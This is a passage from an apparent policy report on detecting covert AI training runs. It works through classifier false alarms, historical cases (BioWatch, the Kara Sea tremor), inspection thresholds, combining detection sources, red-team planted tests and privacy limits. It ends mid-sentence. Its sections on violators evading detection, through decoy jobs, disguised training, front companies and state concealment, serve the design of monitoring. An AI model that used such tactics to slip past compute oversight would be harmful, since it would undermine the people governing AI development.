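Suppose cloud providers run 100,000 large jobs a year that match no declared training run, and ten of those jobs are covert training runs. A workload classifier with the accuracy Rahman and Tajdari measured for theirs checks every job, flagging 98.9 percent of the covert runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the lawful jobs. The authority then checks the flagged jobs again, catching 90 percent of the covert runs among them and wrongly flagging 1 percent of the lawful jobs among them.

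| Group of jobs | Covert runs | Lawful jobs | Chance that a job in the group is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9.9 | 3,060 | 0.3% |
| Flagged by both checks | 8.9 | 31 | 23% |

An alarm from the classifier makes a covert run about 32 times as likely, but more than 99 percent of alarms are still false because the starting probability is only 0.01 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about ten lawful jobs a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, which is about 300 times lower than its current rate.

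The real number of false alarms would probably be higher than 3,060, because the classifier would also flag lawful training runs that are too small to need declaring.

The classifier gives each job a probability of being training. The authority can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which that probability sets off an alarm, but it will then miss more training runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a low threshold to miss as few runs as possible, and a cloud provider to choose a higher one to avoid bothering its customers.

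### What a second check gains and loses

For the second check, an analyst could phone the provider and compare the job's booking and network records with the customer's stated purpose. This would be too slow for 100,000 jobs but is manageable for 3,070. A covert developer is also less likely to hear of the suspicion if the analyst calls the provider instead of the customer.

If all these jobs were in one country, and the treaty body chose 20 jobs to inspect at random from the 3,070 that the classifier flagged, it would have a 6 percent chance of finding at least one covert run. If it chose the 20 from the 40 jobs that both checks flagged, it would find four or five covert runs on average.

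But the second check lets one more covert run escape, which lowers the share of covert runs flagged from 98.9 to 89 percent, below the 95 percent target suggested earlier. The authority can limit this loss by continuing to watch the jobs that passed the second check. Each still has a 0.03 percent chance of being covert, three times the average for all jobs. The second check also takes time, which matters most when runs are short.

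The 23 percent figure also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the jobs that the classifier wrongly flags also tend to mislead the analyst, the analyst might wrongly flag 20 percent of them instead of 1 percent. That would leave 612 false alarms, and only 1.4 percent of alarms would be correct.

### BioWatch had two checks and 149 false alarms

The US government set up the BioWatch network in 2003 to detect airborne biological attacks before people fell ill. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how about 600 devices in more than 30 cities draw air through filters. Laboratories usually test the filters once a day for a genetic signature of each of five dangerous germs. If they find one, they test for several more signatures of the same germ and declare an alarm only if this second test is also positive. The whole process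 takes 12 to 36 hours.

BioWatch raised 149 alarms from 2003 through 2014, and none came from an attack. The most in one year was 31, in 2007. If about 600 devices were already operating then, and each supplied one filter a day, the laboratories tested roughly 219,000 filters that year and had one false alarm for every 7,000. That is a specificity of about 99.99 percent, but every alarm was still false because there were no attacks to detect.

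The second step did not prevent these alarms because it was not independent of the first. Most of them probably came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. The relative's DNA is similar enough to pass both steps. The Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012) reports that a Pentagon working group had been trying to find out how often such germs occur in nature, but officials disbanded it in the rush to deploy BioWatch. To avoid this mistake, an AI authority should run a new classifier on ordinary work for a few months, without acting on its alarms, to learn what sets it off.

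In 2011 and 2012 BioWatch adopted a stricter standard for a positive result and better genetic tests, including one designed to tell the tularemia bacterium from its harmless relatives. Alarms fell from 23 in 2010 to five in 2012 and none in the next two years. GAO did not establish that the changes caused the fall, since the yearly count had always varied a lot. A stricter standard usually also makes a test less sensitive, and GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had no reliable information about what size of attack BioWatch could detect. The two years without alarms therefore don't prove that BioWatch had become a better detector.

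Officials resolved the alarms by looking for other evidence. In October 2003, three devices in Houston gave positive results for tularemia over three days. Hospitals reported no cases, and after a week it was clear that the alarm was false. In August 2008, a device gave a positive result for tularemia at the Democratic National Convention in Denver, on the day Barack Obama was due to accept the presidential nomination. None of the state's own devices had reacted, and hospitals seemed to have no unusual cases. Officials decided to collect more samples, without conspicuous protective suits that might start a panic. Six hours after the first call, they concluded that the alarm was false.

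By 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times, state and local health officials had never ordered an evacuation or given out emergency medicine because of a BioWatch alarm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal agency that would have to rush medicine to a city, told White House aides that it would wait for follow-up samples. Waiting was reasonable given BioWatch's record, but it used up the time the system was supposed to save.

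Homeland Security officials denied that these were false alarms, because the devices had correctly detected an organism. An AI classifier could similarly detect a real training run that turns out to be lawful. The authority should count this as a false alarm, since it takes just as much work to investigate.

BioWatch had cost $1.6 billion by 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019), and it still operates. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, suggests that nobody wanted to take the blame for closing a system that might one day detect an attack. CIDRAP News' *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012) quotes several health officials who defended it on its merits, as far from perfect but worth keeping. An AI authority could make such decisions easier by agreeing in advance how badly a source must perform to be dropped.

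### How much evidence each step needs

An authority can respond to an alarm with anything from a telephone call to a public accusation. Let p be the probability that the job is covert, C the cost of acting if the job is lawful, and L the loss from a missed run. If the authority acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. Acting is better when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

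Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, so the authority should act when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The cost of a false alarm, C, includes more than the inspectors' time. If an inspection stops 10,000 chips for two days, the owner loses about $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. Inspectors may also see trade secrets worth far more than that. A false public accusation can damage relations between governments, and every false alarm makes officials less willing to act on the next one. Providers and staff may also stop reporting if inspectors keep finding nothing when they follow up.

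The table uses invented costs and assumes a missed run causes a loss of $100 million. It also assumes inspectors recognize 95 percent of the covert runs they visit and mistake one lawful job in 200 for a covert run.

| Step | Cost if the job is lawful | Probability needed | Evidence that is strong enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone query to the provider | $20,000 | 0.02% | An alarm from the classifier (0.3%) |
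| Inspection | $5 million | 4.8% | Alarms from both checks (23%) |
| Public accusation | $1 billion | 91% | An inspection that finds a covert run (98%) |

Even a weak alarm justifies a telephone call, because a mistaken call does little harm. The authority has to be almost certain before it accuses anyone, since a mistaken accusation would do ten times as much harm as missing a training run.

If the authority follows these steps, false alarms cost about $61 million a year in telephone queries and $153 million in inspections. It finds 8.5 of the ten covert runs, at a cost of about $25 million per run found. If it skipped the second check and inspected every job the classifier flagged, false alarms would cost $15 billion, far more than the $1 billion cost of letting all ten runs escape.

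The authority should pay owners for what they lose when a false alarm leads to an inspection. Honest owners would then have less reason to resist inspections, and the authority would have more reason to avoid unnecessary ones. Some owners would set off alarms for the money if they could, so the authority should pay only for documented losses, and pay nothing if the owner caused the alarm by failing to declare a training run.

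### When the possible loss is enormous

Anyone who thinks, as Seferis and Fist do, that missing a run is far worse than making an unnecessary inspection may put the loss from a missed run, L, well above $100 million. If L is $10 billion, a probability of only 0.05 percent justifies an inspection, and 9 percent justifies a public accusation. All 3,070 jobs that the classifier flagged would then qualify for inspection. The 40 jobs that both checks flagged would also qualify for public accusation, although three-quarters of them are lawful.

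This happens because the rule compares acting with doing nothing, when the authority usually has a better alternative. Instead of accusing someone on a 23 percent probability, it can inspect first. L should then be only the extra loss from waiting for the inspection. If an inspection takes two weeks, it lasts about a tenth of a 4.5-month run. If the harm grows steadily during the run, waiting costs about $1 billion, and the probability threshold for an accusation rises from 9 percent to 50 percent.

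Inspections are also limited, so using one on a weak alarm leaves one fewer for strong alarms. If the authority has 20 inspections and 3,070 jobs are above the threshold, it should start with the most suspicious jobs, however large L is.

### The Kara Sea tremor

On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. Russia had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests the year before, and American officials confronted Russia about the tremor without waiting to finish checking the evidence.

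According to Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, the CIA alerted senior officials on August 18 that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain strongly, and an American diplomat made a similar complaint in Moscow. On August 27 the U.S. government publicly said the tremor had "explosive characteristics".

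The CIA had reasons to be suspicious. Satellite photographs showed workers on the island lowering equipment into the ground, with cables leading to nearby buildings, as they had before earlier tests. The tremor also came close to 5 a.m., and past Russian tests had also taken place close to the hour. But within about an hour, an international monitoring center in Virginia had automatically located the tremor at sea. A committee led by the CIA set aside the signals from two stations it considered badly calibrated, then concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert left out this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

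The photographs were weak evidence about the tremor, though they seemed to confirm the alarm. They showed that Russia was active at the test site. Russia said it was doing weapons experiments that involved no nuclear fission, and the United States had done similar ones in Nevada that summer.

The monitoring network planned for the treaty would have to sort through about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If one of them were a secret test, and analysts mistook just 0.1 percent of the others for tests, there would be about 20 false alarms for that one real test.

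Seismologists resolved the case with better evidence about the tremor. Richards and Kim (1997) explain that every reasonable estimate placed it under the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometers from the test site, where the water is around 400 meters deep. A test there would have needed a huge drilling operation, and nobody had seen one. Earthquakes produce weaker compression waves, relative to their sideways shear waves, than explosions do. The nearest treaty station was not working that day, but records from another station in northern Finland matched an earthquake. A small aftershock followed about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but one from a small nuclear test on the island would not be detectable.

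In early September the CIA's committee accepted that the tremor was at sea and unconnected with the test site. The CIA did not correct the record publicly until November 4, more than 11 weeks after the tremor, when it announced that an outside panel had found that the tremor "was not nuclear" (CIA, 1997). The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion.

Russia had meanwhile demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL. The monitoring system had correctly located a very small tremor, yet some people used the case to argue that nobody could verify the test ban. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* warned that false alarms damaged the credibility the United States would need to win support against a real violation. Richards and Kim explain that officials found it hard to back down because critics would ask why it had taken so long if they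 accepted that the tremor was an earthquake, and would ask for their evidence if they didn't.

The CIA defended its speed by pointing out that policymakers expect quick answers about possible tests. They did need a quick warning, but waiting a few days for the seismologists before complaining to Moscow would have done little harm, because any test was already over. Delay does more harm when a training run is still in progress, but the authority can make quiet checks in the meantime. It should also decide beforehand who can withdraw an accusation and on what evidence, so that no one has to defend a mistake for weeks.

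### Could a violator hide among false alarms?

A covert developer may benefit from a network that raises many false alarms. If the authority has dismissed 3,000 alarms this year, the developer can claim that the latest one is another malfunction. Suppose the two checks flag 89 percent of covert runs, but tired officials dismiss half of those alarms. The officials then act on only 44.5 percent of covert runs, which is below the 50 percent needed to deter a developer whose gain equals the penalty.

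A violator could also create false alarms on purpose by running lawful jobs that look like disguised training. If 60 such decoys passed both checks, the chance that a flagged job was covert would fall from 23 to 9 percent. Inspectors who checked 20 flagged jobs at random would then find about two covert runs instead of four or five.

Running decoys is risky because each alarm comes from a known site and usually a known customer. If most customers set off at most one alarm a year and one customer sets off 60, the authority has a good reason to inspect that customer first, and a single visit might explain all 60 alarms. The violator could spread the decoys among many front companies, but these cost money and give investigators more people to question.

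An operator will find it harder to blame an alarm on a malfunction if the authority and the operators agree in advance on how to close an alarm. The operator would have to identify the cause by a deadline, handing over more detailed records at each stage, and an inspection would follow if the cause remained unknown. Honest operators should usually be able to explain their own jobs. As the authority learned the common causes of false alarms, it could adjust its detectors to ignore them, but a violator who discovered these adjustments could try to imitate the harmless cases.

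These measures work less well against a government, which can stage a convincing malfunction at a site it controls or keep inspectors out. A treaty could make refusing an inspection a violation, whatever caused the alarm. The other members could then respond to the refusal without proving a covert run.

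## Combining the sources and testing whether the network works

The network's chance of detecting a covert training run depends on who is hiding it. A government that can stage a malfunction at its own site can probably also keep its engineers quiet and leave its chips off the register. A start-up that rents its chips has much less control over what outsiders learn. The comparison below considers violations by a cloud customer, a company with its own data center, and a secret state project.

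### Three sources and three violators

| | Compute reports | Cloud signals | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a cloud customer | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of catching a company with its own data center | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of catching a secret state project | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Average for the two private violators | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| False alarms | Few, mostly late or careless filers | Thousands a year before a second check | Many, but the register explains most honest mistakes |
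| Delay | Up to three months | Days | Often months, though a tip can come before training starts |
| Cost to the authority | Low | Moderate, for software and analysts | Low, or moderate if it guarantees rewards |
| Intrusion | Shows who owns chips and where they are | Shows how customers use chips, but not their code | Can expose trade secrets and the person reporting |
| Incentive to report | Access to new chips, and fear of fines | A legal duty, since reporting may lose a customer | Conscience and rewards, against the risk of retaliation |
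| Fails when | The chips are old, smuggled or made by the state | The developer owns the chips | The team is small, loyal or afraid |

The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has run such a network. The 40 percent for staff falls between the two figures calculated earlier for 200 insiders, 31 percent over 4.5 months and 51 percent over 8.6 months. The differences between violators are better supported than the exact numbers, because a cloud customer buys no chips and so doesn't appear in sellers' records, while a company with its own data center controls its own monitors.

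### What the three catch together

If the sources fail independently, the chance that all three miss a private run is the product of their separate chances of missing it. With the average figures from the table, this is:

(1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.21

The network therefore catches 79 percent of private runs, although no single source catches more than half.

The same calculation for each private violator gives 95 percent for the cloud customer and 73 percent for the company with its own data center. Their average is 84 percent, a little above 79, because compute reports and cloud signals have different blind spots. The calculations below use the more cautious 79 percent. Even that may be too high, because a developer who can choose between renting and owning will prefer to own. Baker and colleagues describe this as a weak link. A violator needs only one way around the rules and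 will usually pick the least risky one, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, unless the least risky way costs too much.

The network is weakest against state projects. Suppose half of all covert runs are state projects, and a single order stops the register, the providers and the staff from reporting them. The network would still catch 79 percent of the private runs but none of the state ones, or about 40 percent overall.

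An authority could overlook this problem even if it knew exactly how well each source performed. Averaged over all runs, private and state, the three sources would catch 15, 25 and 20 percent. Multiplying the chances of a miss as before gives a combined detection rate of 49 percent, but the true rate is 40 percent. The multiplication assumes that when one source misses a run, the others still have their usual chance of catching it, but none of them has any chance of catching a state project.

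Both totals fall short of the 95 percent target suggested earlier. They are also below the roughly 90 percent detection probability that *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives as the IAEA's modeling standard for significant diversions of nuclear material.

Sources can also strengthen one another, since a company that disables its monitors needs technicians who might report it.

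Combining sources also helps to sort real alarms from false ones. In the previous section, a job flagged by two checks had a 23 percent chance of being covert. If a tip then arrives about the same site, and such a tip is 20 times as likely for a covert run as for a lawful one, the chance rises to about 85 percent. One source should still be enough for the authority to start a quiet check, because at least one of the three would flag 79 percent of private runs, while two or more would flag only 35 percent. A second source can justify an inspection.

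### Which source to add

The value of a new source depends on what the existing ones miss. For each type of violator, the gain is:

gain = share of covert runs × share now missed × new source's sensitivity

The first two numbers are 0.5 and 1 for state projects, and 0.5 and 0.21 for private runs. A point of sensitivity against state projects is therefore worth nearly five times as much as one against private runs.

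| Added source | Private runs caught | State projects caught | All covert runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 0% | 40% |
| Another signal that catches half of private runs | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Random inspections that catch 95% of private runs | 99% | 0% | 49% |
| An outside source that catches 30% of state projects | 79% | 30% | 55% |

A large program of domestic inspections would add less than a mediocre source that a state cannot silence, even with the 95 percent chance of detection that Parshall calculates for it. But if state projects made up less than about 40 percent of covert runs, the inspections would add more.

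The outside source is also not enough on its own. If the network still caught only 79 percent of private runs, even perfect detection of state projects would bring the overall detection rate to just under 90 percent.

A source of this kind has to be out of the suspected government's reach. Foreign chip makers' sales records, satellite images and former employees living abroad all qualify to some extent, as does spying by other governments. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They don't think an international body should do its own spying, because that would expose every member to new risks. Countries with weak intelligence services could instead rely on rivals to watch each other, as the United States and China already do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also relies on national intelligence to supplement its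 own monitoring, but does not require any country to provide it.

Other countries may find intelligence hard to check, and the government that supplies it may be unwilling to reveal how it knows. A treaty body should therefore treat intelligence mainly as a reason to investigate, and seek evidence it can show its members.

Nobody knows whether even 30 percent is realistic against a competent state. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has modeled a future deal between the United States and China, and a reader's comment on its *Plan A* quotes the result. The group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for 140 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure does not account for detection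 after the diversion. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more research could improve the analysis considerably.

State projects inside known data centers may become easier to detect. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install single-purpose monitoring hardware at the sites and send its data to a facility that both sides had checked. This would force a covert project to use an undeclared data center, which the scheme would not find.

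### What a silent year proves

If the network operates for a year and finds nothing, either there was no covert training run or the network missed one. Veterinary services face the same uncertainty when a country must show that it is free of a disease in order to export cattle.

Their usual method comes from *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, by Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007). The analyst assumes that the disease is present, draws a "scenario tree" whose branches are the steps that lead to its discovery or to a miss, and assigns a probability to each branch. *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* describes these steps for livestock diseases that farmers report. An animal must show visible signs, its keeper must notify someone, and a laboratory must test the animal.

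The tree divides herds or animals into groups with different risks, and each way of looking for the disease gets its own branch. The analyst calculates how sensitive each way is, then combines the results, allowing for any dependence between them. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* covers dependence within and between sources.

Analysts also have to choose how much disease they are trying to rule out, which they call the design prevalence. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of ways to show that a population is free of an infection, give the formula for one source:

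sensitivity = 1 − (1 − design prevalence × sensitivity per animal)ⁿ

Here n is the number of animals tested. If the disease, when present, infects at least 1 percent of cattle, and the test detects 90 percent of infected animals, then testing 300 cattle gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.009)³⁰⁰, or 93 percent, of finding it.

For covert training, the thing to rule out is a single run, since one could be enough to cause harm. A tree for staff reports on a company with its own data center might have three steps:

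1. At least one insider learns that the run is undeclared (95 percent).
2. An insider reports it within 8.6 months (50 percent).
3. The authority confirms the report before the run ends (85 percent).

Multiplying these gives the 40 percent in the table. The tree also shows that improving the second step would help more than improving the third. Raising the second to 80 percent would lift the total to 65 percent, while raising the third to 100 percent would lift it only to 47.5 percent. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* similarly worked backward for Swiss cattle, starting from the sensitivity the country needed to calculate how many farms to test and which high-risk farms to include.

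For the state project, the tree has an extra step at the top for whether the government has silenced the sources. If it has, the probabilities further down no longer matter. An analyst who draws three separate trees and multiplies the results will leave this step out.

Once the analyst knows the network's sensitivity, Bayes' theorem shows how far silence should change the estimate. Let the prior be the probability of a covert run before the year began. After a silent year it becomes:

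prior × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior)]

With a prior of 10 percent and a sensitivity of 79 percent, the probability after a silent year is 0.021 ÷ 0.921, or 2.3 percent. With a sensitivity of 40 percent, it is 6.3 percent. The silent year reduces the probability by more than three-quarters in the first case and by little more than a third in the second.

More silent years solve the problem only for private runs. The next table splits the 10 percent prior equally between an ongoing private project and an ongoing state project.

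| Probability of a hidden project | At the start | After one silent year | After ten silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 5% | 1.1% | Almost zero |
| State | 5% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Either | 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

If a state project would produce no signals, their absence is not evidence against it. The probability of a state project rises slightly, because the lack of signals makes the alternative much less likely. It would rise further if new state projects could start each year. Meletis and colleagues explain that veterinary analysts likewise add the chance of a new infection at each update, so old evidence that there is no infection gradually loses its value.

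The method also assumes that the whole system never gives a final false alarm, because officials investigate every positive result until they resolve it. An AI authority would have to do the same. If a government refused an inspection and the alarm remained unresolved, the year would not count as silent.

The prior is harder to defend than the formula. Meletis and colleagues say that data can rarely supply the probability that a disease will arrive, so analysts have to treat it as a reasoned belief. Rival governments will hold very different beliefs. A government that starts out seeing a 50 percent chance that its rival is training covertly would still put the chance at 17 percent after a year with no detections from the 79 percent network, and at 38 percent with the 40 percent network.

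The acceptable level of suspicion is a political decision. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

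Since 2013 the EU has classed countries as having a "negligible risk" of classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, instead of calling them free of it. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that the disease's long incubation and the lack of a test for live animals make it difficult to show that a country is free of it. An AI authority could likewise publish a probability for each type of violator and never announce that a country has no covert runs.

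### Testing the network with planted cases

All of these results depend on guessed sensitivities. Running the network will not correct the guesses, because a network that finds nothing could be excellent or useless. Even discovering a missed case later helps little, since, as Meletis and colleagues point out, a single miss is compatible with any sensitivity below 100 percent.

The authority can learn more by hiding its own test cases. To test cloud signals, a small team could rent 2,000 chips from three providers under two company names, then train a harmless model while disguising the work. Two weeks of this would cost about $1.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. To test compute reports, the team could ask a cooperative owner to leave 2,000 chips out of its quarterly report and see whether anyone notices that the report doesn't match the sellers' records.

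Staff reports are harder to test. A realistic tip from a volunteer shows how quickly the authority responds, but not whether a frightened engineer would have sent it. Scher suggests sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit researchers or rent chips for a covert project, to catch people willing to take part. The stings would also show how many of the people approached report the offer. Declining a stranger's offer is much easier than informing on colleagues, so the result would probably be an upper limit. Frequent stings could make researchers distrust the authority, which would reduce real reports.

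Each test should record whether the network detected the test case and how long it took. Daley observes that a regime provides information but no warning if it finds a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. A test case found after the detection window should therefore count as missed.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of the network's sensitivity. If the network catches 16 of 20 planted cases, the best estimate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 95 percent of cases, it would have to catch 59 in a row. Few authorities could afford 59 full exercises, so they should run many cheap tests of single steps in the scenario tree and a few tests of the whole network.

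Planted cases also test the network only against tricks that the testers think of. The people who hide them should therefore not be the people who designed the detectors, and they should be rewarded for evading detection. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with pilot programs, then inviting attacks from intelligence agencies or through an international competition, and only then installing equipment everywhere. They wrote in 2025 that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work. Scher and Thiergart think that several incomplete mechanisms could together form an effective regime, and they also call for stress tests.

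Testing whether the network can detect a secret state project requires a separate exercise, with a government playing the violator. Two treaty members could each hide a mock site with the help of their security services, while the treaty body and the other members tried to find both sites. The exercise could also rehearse challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one at short notice, and the inspected member cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. A government might not use its best methods of concealment while rivals were watching, so a good result could overstate the network's ability to detect a real project.

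Governments that dislike a treaty could dismiss favorable test results as rigged, or present every miss as proof that verification is hopeless. Daley recommends that the parties agree beforehand on which kinds of evasion to test, disclose who is funding the tests, have independent teams repeat them, and publish the conclusions with confidence intervals. A jointly trusted panel could keep the most sensitive methods secret. The Group of Scientific Experts provides a precedent. It spent two decades testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Daley warns that there will not be that much time for AI and suggests short test cycles, which could begin unofficially.

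### Estimating how many clusters nobody has found

If the network finds some violations, analysts can use the overlap between its sources to estimate how many it missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries marks.

Suppose compute reports expose 12 undeclared clusters and staff reports expose 10, with six clusters appearing on both lists. Staff found six of the 12 that compute reports had found, or half. If they also found half of all the undeclared clusters, their 10 finds imply that there are 20:

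12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two lists together contain 16 different clusters, so about four of the estimated 20 are still hidden. The method also estimates each source's sensitivity without planted cases, at 12 in 20, or 60 percent, for compute reports and 50 percent for staff reports. It works better for undeclared clusters than for covert runs, because there may be dozens of undeclared clusters, many belonging to owners who simply failed to file.

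The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It would have been 24 with five clusters in common instead of six, and 17 with seven.

Dependence between the sources causes a more serious error. If both tend to find the same conspicuous clusters, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. This also happens when one source prompts the other, for example when a tip leads officials to recheck a company's chip records, so the authority should note which source found each cluster without help. If the sources tend to find different clusters, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Compute reports and cloud signals would probably have this problem, since compute reports are better at finding owners and cloud signals are better at finding renters. If they had found 12 and 10 clusters with only two in common, the formula would give 60, even if the true number were 20.

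The estimate falls furthest below the true total when both sources miss the same clusters. Suppose there are 40 undeclared clusters, and 20 belong to a state that has hidden them from both sources. Compute reports and staff still find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with six in common, so the formula still gives 20. A third source can reveal some kinds of dependence between sources, because the three possible pairs will give conflicting totals, but it will not reveal clusters that all three sources miss. The authority can check for this problem by planting clusters that imitate a state's methods of concealment. If none of them appears on any list, the estimate covers only the clusters that the network could have found.

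## Limiting what the network collects and who can use it

The records that help a network find hidden clusters could also expose the lawful business of thousands of firms. A list of linked cloud jobs could reveal which company is preparing a new product, and hourly electricity readings can show when a household is asleep. A search for hidden loads can spread widely, as a California utility's experience shows, so an authority's promise not to misuse such records may not be enough.

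### The search for cannabis growers in Sacramento

For more than a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District helped police look for people growing cannabis indoors. Police asked the utility several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers for heavy electricity use or suspicious hourly patterns, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the people who sued over the program. The utility passed on more than 33,000 tips.

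Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The lower figure works out to an average load of 3.8 kilowatts, which a large house with air conditioning can reach. One of the utility's analysts admitted using 3,500 kilowatt-hours the month before.

In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, plaintiff Alfonso Nguyen describes two visits from sheriff's deputies who demanded to search the house. On the first, a deputy pushed Nguyen's wheelchair aside to get in. On the second, deputies said the house used too much electricity and accused Nguyen of growing cannabis, which nobody there had ever done. EFF also says that owners of Asian descent received more than 85 percent of the city's fines, and that a police official removed non-Asian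 names from one of the utility's lists.

In November 2025 the county court ruled that the program broke a state privacy law. The utility had argued that it was assisting an ongoing investigation, but the court found that regular requests for whole zip codes, without evidence of a particular crime, did not count as one. The court rejected a separate claim under the state constitution's limits on searches. In January 2026 the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered the utility to stop giving police zip-code lists without an ongoing investigation. The order does not restrict what the utility may analyze itself.

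A utility that screened its customers for training clusters might face a similar lawsuit unless a new law authorized the search. Parshall notes that American businesses have less constitutional protection from searches than households do, and that a 16-chip cluster uses about seven times as much power as Sacramento's threshold. For now, an AI authority could leave homes out of the screening.

### Tests that an outsider can check

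Scher warns that governments could misuse verification tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. "Without watching everyone" should therefore be a set of conditions that an outsider can check:

| Question | The design passes if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| How many people and firms does it observe? | It collects nothing on households and publishes the number of firms | Compare the number with providers' and utilities' records |
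| What content does it read? | Nobody reads a customer's code, data or messages without a warrant | Examine a sample of the stored records |
| How long does it keep data? | It deletes records of unflagged activity by a fixed date | Plant a dummy record and look for it after that date |
| Who may search the data? | Only named staff can, and each search has a case number | Trace a sample of searches back to their case files |
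| Can the data serve another purpose? | The law forbids sharing with police, tax or trade officials | Send trial requests from other agencies |

The Sacramento program would have failed on the number of people it observed, its rules for searches and its use of billing data for purposes other than billing.

The number of firms observed would be hardest to limit when an AI sentinel network screens electricity use. Finding 16-chip clusters would require analyzing data from about 21 million American commercial and industrial meters. If utilities did the analysis themselves and reported only the roughly 7,000 buildings with unusually steady loads, the authority would receive reports on about one meter in 3,000. By comparison, Sacramento's police received about one tip for every 20 customers, although some tips may have concerned the same household.

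### Leaving ordinary users out

Size thresholds protect the most people because the network never collects records on anyone below them. Baker and colleagues would require declarations only from organizations that own or use thousands of AI chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think an agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics cards too. They expect intelligence agencies and data center inspections to detect a state or large company that gathered enough of these cards to matter. Distributors could also show, for a random sample of cards, that the buyers were ordinary consumers.

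A higher threshold lets more covert runs escape. If only owners of 2,000 or more chips had to report, a single owner could hold almost enough for the 24-month run without telling anyone. Under the 500-chip trigger, those chips would have to be split among at least five owners to go unreported. An electricity search limited to 2,000-chip clusters would involve fewer than a thousand large American sites, instead of the 943,000 buildings that average over 25 kilowatts, but it would miss a developer who spread the same run over 131 small sites.

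### Watching without names or content

The scheme by Seferis and Fist for linking cloud jobs uses customer codes in place of names. Each provider would verify the customer's identity, then use a secret key to turn the company's registration number into a code. Every provider has to produce the same code for the same customer so that the customer's jobs can be added up. If the code didn't depend on a secret key, anyone could encode every number in a public company register and look for matches.

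These codes don't make detection harder if the developer rents under one company name. If it uses two companies, an analyst who saw their names might notice that they share a director, but the codes would hide this. Providers can mostly fix that problem by adding a second code for the customer's ultimate owner. After an alarm, the authority would have to ask the provider for the customer's name. If that took two days, that would be about 1.5 percent of a 4.5-month training run. The codes would not hide the largest customers' identities well, because few companies rent 10,000 chips at a time.

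If a network only needs to detect whether a large undeclared training run is under way, it loses little accuracy by not reading customers' content. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed about 1 percent of training overall, and 13 to 57 percent under the hardest unfamiliar disguises. Reading customers' code could at most catch the training that the classifier missed, and only if the reader recognized every disguise.

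Checking what a model is for, or exactly how a developer trained it, is much harder without seeing the customer's code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a judgment by Heim and colleagues that detailed checks were not yet possible without that access, though secure processing areas inside chips may change this. Sensors outside the chips also avoid reading code or data, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes as an open question how tightly their measurements can bound the amount of hidden computing.

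*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a form of compute accounting that would not reveal to the inspector what jobs a data center ran. The chips would produce receipts proving that no job contributed to a training run above the threshold, and that the jobs together account for the data center's whole capacity.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a method that works from outside the chips:

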